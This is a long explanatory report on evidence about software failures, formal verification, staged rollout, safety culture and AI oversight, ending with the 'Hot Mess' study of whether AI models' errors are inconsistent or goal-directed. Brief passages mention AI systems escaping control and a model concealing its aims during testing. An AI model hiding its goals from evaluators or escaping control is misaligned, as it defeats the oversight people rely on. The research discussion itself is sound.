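
Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, classified 387 errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Few were coding mistakes. Among the errors that could have endangered a spacecraft, most of those in which the software did the wrong thing came from missed or misunderstood requirements, about three in five on Voyager and four in five on Galileo. The other large group came from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Programmers had presumably caught many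 coding mistakes before this stage, so the figures describe only the dangerous errors that survived early checks.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, studied industrial control systems in *Out of Control*, first published in 1995. It assigned each of 34 incidents a primary cause:

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
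| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The regulator cautioned that 34 incidents are too few for firm statistics. Not all of them were software failures, and an inspector who looks for a root cause can nearly always find something that the specification should have mentioned. Even so, the two studies used quite different material and support the same conclusion. The Boeing 737 MAX also fits the pattern, because its software met an unsafe specification.

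*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they cut off all or most users. In 92% of those 48, the software detected an ordinary error and signalled it correctly, but the code meant to handle the error did the wrong thing.

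Many of these mistakes were elementary. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty, only recorded the error, shut down far more than it needed to, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. In another 23%, a test that ran each line of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. Three computers or fewer were enough to reproduce nearly all of the 198 failures. Yuan and colleagues wrote a small program to search for the most common mistakes, ran it on nine systems and found 143 bugs and bad practices that the developers fixed or confirmed.

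Databases are designed with less care than spacecraft, which probably explains much of the difference in the defects that cause them to fail. Where developers have already worked hard to remove coding errors, the dangerous errors that remain are mostly misunderstandings about what the system should do. In other software, there are still easy improvements to make. For example, error-handling code is likely to contain undetected defects because it runs only when something else has gone wrong, and developers seldom test it.

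### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of a sample of tests. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must never do, and a model of the machine it runs on. The proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. For the hospital pump, engineers could prove that no order above the limit in the table ever starts the motor. This would not show that the limit itself is right, so the proof would still hold if the technician had typed 50 instead of 5.

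Until recently, formal verification took so much work that it was used only for small, important programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or little more than 400 lines of code per person per year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), are eight times as long as the compiler.

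Researchers have checked whether verification is worth the effort by running random tests on verified programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found more than 325 bugs in a range of compilers. CompCert, a verified compiler, was the only one whose current version they could not make produce wrong code after about six years of computer time. They had earlier found bugs in its unverified parts. *Keel* (2026) describes a similar comparison between two programs that check proofs inside the Linux operating system. About 64 million altered inputs caused no failure in the verified checker, while the same tests exposed five bugs in the unverified one.

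Bugs in formally verified systems tend to be in the parts that the proofs don't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, all outside the proven parts. They were mainly in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, but also in the specifications and the verification tools.

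Formal verification has since come to require much less work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to find crashes. Each proof shows that a test program would never crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 test programs and that the work took a few weeks.

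The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because a proof checker verifies them. Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. In the process, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed.

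The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new work proved. The seL4 team proved that the kernel fully meets its specification. Most of the October proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, though some of the tests check more, for example that a file is unchanged after being compressed and restored. A library can therefore pass and still return the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, deals with such errors, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. *Pre-QED* (2026) questions whether fuzz tests are a suitable basis for proofs.

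The proofs also use a simplified model of a RISC-V processor that runs one task at a time, so they do not cover faulty hardware or timing errors between tasks. They can rule out the kind of error that caused CrowdStrike's crash, reading past the end of a list, but not race conditions like those in the Therac-25 and FirstEnergy's alarm program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a whole-program proof for x86 processors, which are much more common.

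Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to getting the specification right. Their company sells help with specifications, but the failure studies support their argument. If a large share of dangerous errors are misunderstandings about what a system should do, proving that software meets a mistaken specification will leave those errors in place. Specifications can be partly tested, for example by comparing verified software with an existing program. Anthropic's project also produced a verified interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python, and compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the exceptions were known oddities.

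Within its limits, a proof is the only method in this section that protects equally against accidents and attacks, because it covers the inputs an attacker would choose as well as those that occur by chance. The benefit for AI systems is indirect. Engineers can verify the restrictions around a model, such as the rule that only one account can empty the hospital's store of deleted records, but they cannot verify the model's judgement.

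### Staged rollout and rollback

Developers who can't remove every defect can limit how many machines each defect reaches. In a staged rollout, they release a change to a few machines and watch them, then either widen the release or, if something goes wrong, roll back to the previous version. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

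Evidence from Google strongly supports concentrating on changes when trying to prevent outages. In *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), Google engineers analysed thousands of their outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 100 failures in Google's networks and found that about 70% happened during planned work on them.

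There is less evidence that staged release prevents outages. In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe software that monitors rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud for faults and decides whether each rollout should continue. They report that over 18 months it caught every harmful change to the machines that run customers' programs, and that 92% of its alarms about those machines were correct. These are Microsoft's figures for its own system, with no comparison group that released changes all at once. Large providers are unlikely to run such a comparison. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that staged release almost certainly helps with defects that appear quickly.

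A trial can miss slow or rare defects. If a defect crashes one machine in 10,000 each day, a day's trial on 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 machines for a day, by the same factor of three that applies to reliability testing. Adding machines doesn't help if the conditions that trigger the defect don't arise during the trial, as with the July change behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026.

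A hurried rollback can make a failure worse. In 2012 the American share-trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one of them. On 1 August a signal meant for the new software activated a disused function on that server, which began to send out millions of unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven servers, and the same signal then activated the old function on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

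Attackers can plan around a staged release. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, long enough to outlast most trials. Staged releases also delay fixes for flaws that attackers are already using.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can return users to the previous version within hours. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and a rollback doesn't restore records an agent has deleted.

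## Safety culture: what surveys, field studies and trials found

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger in daily work. Other precautions depend on it. A staged rollout protects nobody if managers skip the first stage to meet a deadline, and a hazard analysis does little good if engineers are afraid to show it to the people in charge. Investigators have blamed poor safety culture for some of the worst accidents of the past fifty years. It is harder to establish whether a better culture prevents accidents, and whether anyone can deliberately improve one.

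### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority".

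The group admitted that there was no consensus on what the term meant and that attitudes are intangible. It therefore listed visible signs of a good culture, such as clear responsibilities, enough staff to work without haste and, in large organisations, an independent unit that monitors safety and reports to senior managers. It expected most managers to reply, "this is what we do already". There is still no universal definition, according to RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, and the competing versions include "a safety ethic" and "the way we do things around here".

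Experts also revised their explanation of the Chernobyl accident. A later review, summarised in Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, agreed that the operators had put the reactor into a state that made an accident almost certain. But it found that nobody had given them clear rules against doing so or told them how dangerous the reactor was at low power. On that account, the operators' attitudes mattered less than the failures of the people who designed the reactor and wrote the instructions.

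### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known study of how an organisation gets used to a danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience of from earlier flights. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C).

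The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She had expected to find misconduct, she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, because the official report suggested to her that managers had knowingly broken rules. In the archives she found that NASA had followed its own procedures. She attributed the accident to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what a design requires because each time they do, nothing terrible happens.

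The shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When gas first eroded one, engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and flew again. That decision became a precedent. Later erosion seemed to confirm that the joint was behaving as predicted, and engineers accepted slightly worse damage each time. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, adds that the warnings were confusing at the time because a flight with damage was often followed by several with less or none.

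A stronger warning came in January 1985 when, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first seal in a joint and reached the second. Engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. A year later they had no test results to help them persuade the managers. Twenty-four safe flights had also led many people at NASA to think of the shuttle as a proven vehicle, but 24 flights without a loss are too few to rule out a loss rate of one in nine with 95% confidence.

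Vaughan thought two other conditions kept the pattern going. NASA depended on Congress for money each year and had to keep to a launch schedule, so it stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to investigate ambiguous ones. Senior reviewers knew about the erosion, but they relied on the project's own engineers for information and had no independent way to tell how serious it was.

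Historians still disagree about how to interpret the evidence from the Challenger accident. The presidential commission blamed managers for failing to pass on what they knew, but *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, questions that interpretation. Replacing managers would help prevent accidents if they had hidden a known danger, but it would do little if their successors would learn to see the danger in the same way.

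### Columbia, seventeen years later

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures, although the design did not allow for any foam loss. In October 2002 a large piece of foam had struck a booster. NASA classified that event lower than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a remedy until after Columbia's flight.

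Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after launch and asked three times for military images of the shuttle's wing. Managers who did not consider the foam dangerous blocked or deflected each request. A computer model predicted that the foam might have penetrated the wing's protection, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. The model had not been designed for a piece of foam that size. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe. Some engineers told the board they had feared ridicule if they pressed the point. Safety staff attended the meetings but hardly challenged anyone.

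The commission that investigated Challenger told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. According to Vaughan, budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other reforms. NASA never fully tried independent oversight, so the Columbia accident is weak evidence that such oversight fails.

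The two inquiries are also not fully independent, which weakens their support for each other. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter that compares the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Both inquiries followed the loss of a shuttle, so they cannot show how often people normalise a fault without disaster.

### Safety climate surveys and injuries

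To compare many organisations, researchers usually use questionnaires, asking staff, for example, whether a supervisor would stop dangerous work even if it was behind schedule. The answers measure safety climate, which is the staff's current view of how much safety matters where they work. Researchers then compare the scores with accident or injury records.

Three meta-analyses, by Sharon Clarke (2006), Michael Christian and colleagues (2009), and Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010), pooled the results of many such studies and reached broadly similar conclusions. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship between climate and injuries, and −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer injuries.

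| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate scores and accidents | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of the climate, and accidents and injuries | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A work group's shared view, and accidents and injuries | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | An organisation's climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and the organisation's later climate | −0.29 |

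These relationships are modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that about 58% of workplaces with a below-average safety climate have an above-average injury rate, compared with 42% of those with an above-average climate. That difference is too small to predict which workplace will have the next accident.

The last two rows of the table suggest that part of the relationship comes from accidents affecting survey answers. After an injury, staff may rate their employer's commitment to safety lower in a later survey. Clarke, however, found a dependable link only in studies that counted accidents after the survey. The two analyses differ on which order gives the stronger result, but both found a relationship when the survey came first.

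A link between safety climate and injuries may have another explanation, because dangerous or stressful work can both lower a climate score and cause injuries. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* found that climate was related to accident risk only indirectly, through stress. *Enhancing hospital safety* reports a much stronger link in hospitals, with a coefficient of 0.62, but that link is between climate and safety performance, which includes behaviour such as following rules and joining in safety work. It also cautions that research has not yet established cause and effect.

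Under-reporting probably hides part of the difference in injury rates between firms with good and poor safety climates. In 2008 Tahira Probst and colleagues compared American construction firms' official injury logs with their medical claims. Firms with a poor safety climate had left 81% of reportable injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for firms with a good one. A firm that logs 19% of its injuries could therefore have about 2.8 times as many as a firm that logs 53%, and still report the same number.

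The greatest difficulty with these studies is that they mostly concern falls, cuts and strains, which have different causes from disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant's processes were safe. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, while managers were visiting partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. AI companies and cloud providers have hardly any workplace injuries, so researchers would first have to show that safety climate scores predict something else there, such as outages.

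### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have tested the World Health Organization's surgical checklist as a way of changing how people work together. The team goes through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name, confirm the patient and the operation, and say what might go wrong. This is meant to make it easier for a nurse to interrupt a surgeon.

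Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. Deaths fell by almost half. Ontario then began requiring hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared operations done before and after 101 hospitals there adopted one, more than 200,000 operations in all.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
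|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. The figures are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which includes a modest benefit but not one as large as the one found in 2009.

The results differed partly because the hospitals started with different death rates. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries. At the four in richer countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could have been due to chance. The study had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvements in those months would have made the checklist look more effective. Staff at its hospitals also had training and local leaders who wanted the checklist to work. Ontario's hospitals reported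 using the checklist in nearly every operation, but staff could have completed the form without stopping to talk.

Later studies with better designs fall between the two. In a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, surgical departments began using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that drop could have been chance. At 74 American veterans' hospitals that trained surgical teams in both communication and checklists, deaths fell by 18% in a year, compared with 7% at 34 hospitals still waiting for the training. Checklists probably help where teams learn to use them to prompt conversation, but there is little evidence that ordering teams to fill them in does much. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, complain that computing firms often treat checklists as a standard to pass, when their value lies in getting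 people to raise and share concerns.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

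The FAA responded with a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA had NASA run the scheme from 1976. NASA removes names before analysing the reports. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. American law also separates crash investigations from decisions about blame. The historian Peter Galison describes how the government deliberately kept the conclusions of air accident investigations out of court.

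The scheme has collected well over a million reports and has led to many warnings about confusing procedures and equipment. Its effect on the number of crashes is unknown, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved in the decades when flying became much safer, and there is no similar country without such a scheme to compare. Like Neumann's catalogue, the reports do not show how common a problem is.

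A rise in reports may be a good sign. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because staff felt able to admit them. Researchers studying high-reliability organizations had seen the same principle on aircraft carriers, where sailors faced no punishment for a false alarm.

Software firms have adopted a version of this called the blameless review. After an outage, engineers write down what happened and why each action seemed reasonable at the time, and the firm does not discipline anyone for an honest mistake. Google's finding that changes trigger most outages came from thousands of these reports, so the reviews do produce useful knowledge. There is much less evidence that they reduce outages. Surveys by Google's DORA research group link open, low-blame cultures with better software delivery, but the same respondents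 rate both the culture and the results.

Google combines these reviews with an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month (0.1% × 43,200 minutes). If outages use up the 43 minutes, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, think this succeeds because leaders agree in advance to accept delays. An executive can still overrule the agreement, but that is embarrassing and requires an explanation. The arrangement works for outages partly because they cost the company money, so executives have less reason to keep to it when the harm falls on other people.

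A blameless review also assumes that everyone acted in good faith. That assumption is usually correct for accidents, but an insider who meant harm could exploit it, so a firm that fears sabotage needs a separate way to investigate suspicious events.

### Whether anyone can change a culture on purpose

Investigators usually diagnose a bad culture after an accident, when they already know that the organisation failed. The same habits can look admirable beforehand. People admired NASA's "can-do" attitude until the Challenger commission described how it had taken staff and money away from safety work. The diagnosis adds little to the fact that an accident happened unless investigators say in advance what a bad culture looks like and then find it less often in organisations without accidents.

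Kroll and colleagues think culture matters a great deal but warn against treating it as something a company can install. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture as an operating system. They also point to experiments in which researchers told one group member to argue against the majority. This had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was only a role. Similarly, an official critic at a company may change nothing without access to information and some influence over the decision.

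The evidence is better for narrower changes. In a study that Dov Zohar published in 2002, supervisors at an Israeli maintenance centre received weekly reports on how often they talked to their workers about safety. They began to talk about it more often, and minor injuries fell. Comparison groups showed no similar changes. Outside inspections can also reduce injuries. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that regulators had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with similar workplaces that had not been chosen. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces. Both studies measured ordinary injuries, which happen often enough for researchers to detect a change.

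### Organisational accidents at AI companies

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list weak organisations as one of four main sources of AI catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape control. They argue that a serious accident could happen even without malicious intent or competitive pressure. They believe AI companies understand their technology less well than engineers understand nuclear reactors, and work under looser standards.

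They illustrate the danger with a fictional company. Its chief risk officer warns that the next model could help people break into critical systems. The other executives reply that competitors do less and that nothing went wrong last time. The officer gives in, later resigns, and cannot speak publicly because of an agreement not to criticise the company. Terrorists then use a new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The harm in this story is an attack, but the kind of reasoning that Vaughan found at NASA makes it possible, so a weak safety culture can increase the danger from attacks as well as accidents.

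Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies appoint a chief risk officer, have an internal audit team report directly to the board, and demonstrate that a model will be safe before they train it. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its safety work or presents ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as safety research. They support their recommendations with historical cases and with practice in banking and medicine, but they don't measure how much any recommendation reduces accidents.

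Their view that Challenger and Chernobyl happened under little competitive pressure is open to challenge as a reading of history. The Columbia board and Vaughan blamed schedule and budget pressure at NASA, and Kroll and colleagues describe a Soviet government that rushed reactor construction and delayed Chernobyl's fatal test so that factories could meet production quotas. Rivals are only one source of haste, so slowing the race between AI companies would not remove it.

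### Kroll and colleagues on unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues argue that most disasters come from well-known organisational failings, and that AI companies are repeating them. They list six:

| Failing | Earlier example | Possible form at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger | Staff treat good test scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | The company rewards releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
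| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Managers justify haste by talk of an "AI race" |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts taken for a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters on a model replace analysis of how people use it |
| Pushing responsibility downwards | A fatal Uber test-car crash in 2018 | A person who checks the output takes the blame for it |

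The bank's case shows how a warning can be lost without anyone hiding it. A test by its risk staff showed that rising interest rates would badly damage its investments. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change. The last failing in the table, diffusion of responsibility, may not be limited to people, since researchers have reported something similar in teams of AI agents.

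The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but it does not show how dangerous each failing is, because all its examples ended badly. Kroll and colleagues concede that little research has examined whether popular remedies, such as documenting a model's training data, improve safety.

They go further and reject the question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, along with risk from hypothetical future inventions. In their view, harm arises when parts of a real system interact, and concern about apocalyptic scenarios draws attention away from people AI is already harming. They also accuse researchers who study such scenarios of ignoring safety science.

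Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued for the opposite approach. They accepted that AI was not yet advanced enough to pose every risk they described, but thought that waiting until it was could leave too little time to act. The charge of ignoring safety science also fits their paper poorly, since its section on organisations draws on Perrow, high-reliability research and the history of safety culture.

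Hazard analysis has always examined systems before they cause harm, and often before they exist. Kroll and colleagues recommend one such method, the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Mylius's trial of STPA on an untrustworthy research agent shows that the methods they favour can also examine the kind of scenario they would set aside. Their strongest argument for setting it aside is that an analyst who studies a real hospital or bank can identify a particular missing safeguard, while a story about a future superintelligence may suggest nothing that anyone can test. This is more useful as advice on how to study future risks than as a reason to ignore them.

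### Safety teams, auditors and protection for staff

In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted deadlines for commitments made to the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

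The IAEA's advisers recommended something like internal safety teams in 1991, but no trial has shown how much such teams help. NASA's experience suggests that it matters who funds them and whether they can delay a release. If a team depends on product managers for its budget, it is in the same position as NASA's safety staff, who still depended on program managers for funding after the Challenger accident.

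In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors checked some of their measurements. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will be using the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Auditing a model is also harder than measuring pollution, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe.

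A government body could check the auditors' work if it were independent itself. The US government's centre for testing AI is part of the Commerce Department, but officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, already requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers involve actual harm. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme deals mainly with near misses, so its record is only limited evidence that such a law would work. A company that fears penalties or bad publicity may also interpret "incident" narrowly, much as construction firms left injuries out of their logs.

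The same law protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The best evidence for protecting whistleblowers comes from finance. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. Somebody knew about those frauds, and legal protection would likewise help an engineer who recognises a danger but fears dismissal, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' story. It would have done little about the foam on Columbia's fuel tank, which NASA's managers already knew about and regarded as routine.

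## How advanced AI systems fail: experiments and incidents

The safety teams and auditors that AI companies have promised will need to know what kind of failure to look for. An advanced AI system might cause harm by erratically doing something senseless that it would not do if given the same task again. Or it might consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The usual safeguards against accidents work better against erratic failures.

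### Splitting errors into bias and variance

To find out which kind of failure is more common, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked AI models the same questions many times and compared the answers. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and borrowed a standard method from statistics. A model's bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one. Its variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. For squared errors, the two add up exactly:

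error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right dose of a painkiller is 4 milligrams an hour, and a hospital asks three AI models for the dose many times:

| Answers (mg an hour) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
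|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 half the time, 6 half the time | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 half the time, 8 half the time | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models miss the right dose by the same amount each time. Averaging many answers would give the hospital the right dose with the second model but not with the first. Incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from inconsistency, not the size of the error, so a model whose answers varied between 3.9 and 4.1 milligrams would also score 1, although it would be almost harmless.

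For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this split based on the probabilities of the answer options. Two other versions gave similar results.

### The "Hot Mess" results

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety topics such as their own disconnection. In most experiments, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question.

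On every task, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. To check whether this was only because harder questions take more reasoning, they split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. They found the same pattern in the software tasks when they compared runs with many actions to runs with few.

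Telling a model to reason for longer had a small opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself may therefore not be the cause. An unusually long answer may partly be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy.

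In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system competently pursuing the wrong goal. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals. A model that had thoroughly learned the wrong objective would make consistent errors, which could account for most of its remaining error as other errors shrank.

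### Whether inconsistent answers predict accidents

The main critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), appeared online within weeks. RobertM objects that the share of error due to variance does not show how large the error is. If a very capable model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all its error counts as incoherent, but that is no reason to think it would not pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

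Rare but consistent errors can also do more damage than frequent random ones. Suppose an AI agent processes a million patient records and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a random mistake on each one. It will damage about 1,000 records. If the hospital runs the task twice and has staff examine every disagreement, only about one mistake will get through, because both runs have to go wrong on the same record. Now suppose the agent instead mishandles every record with an unusual name format, which is 1 record in 10,000. It will damage only 100 records, but a second run will repeat every mistake, so all 100 will get through.

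Hägele and colleagues found the same effect in their own data. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

RobertM also points out that bias may come from inability. A weak model that always gets the same sum wrong has high bias, but it isn't pursuing a goal. A commenter on the post noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent. Neither measure would reveal the aims of a model that concealed them during testing.

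One of the paper's authors replied that some of these points were right, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

David Johnston defended the research in the same discussion. He argued that if AI systems became good at reaching goals before they had learned the right ones, their failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against that danger, though perhaps weak. RobertM thinks the experiments provide no meaningful evidence either way.

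*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an alternative explanation for the finding about long reasoning. It suggests that a short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can make almost any answer look plausible. The longer half of the responses would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model.

None of these experiments compared incoherence scores with accidents in real use. The scores measure whether a model repeats its answer when asked the same question again, but a disaster may result from a single run.

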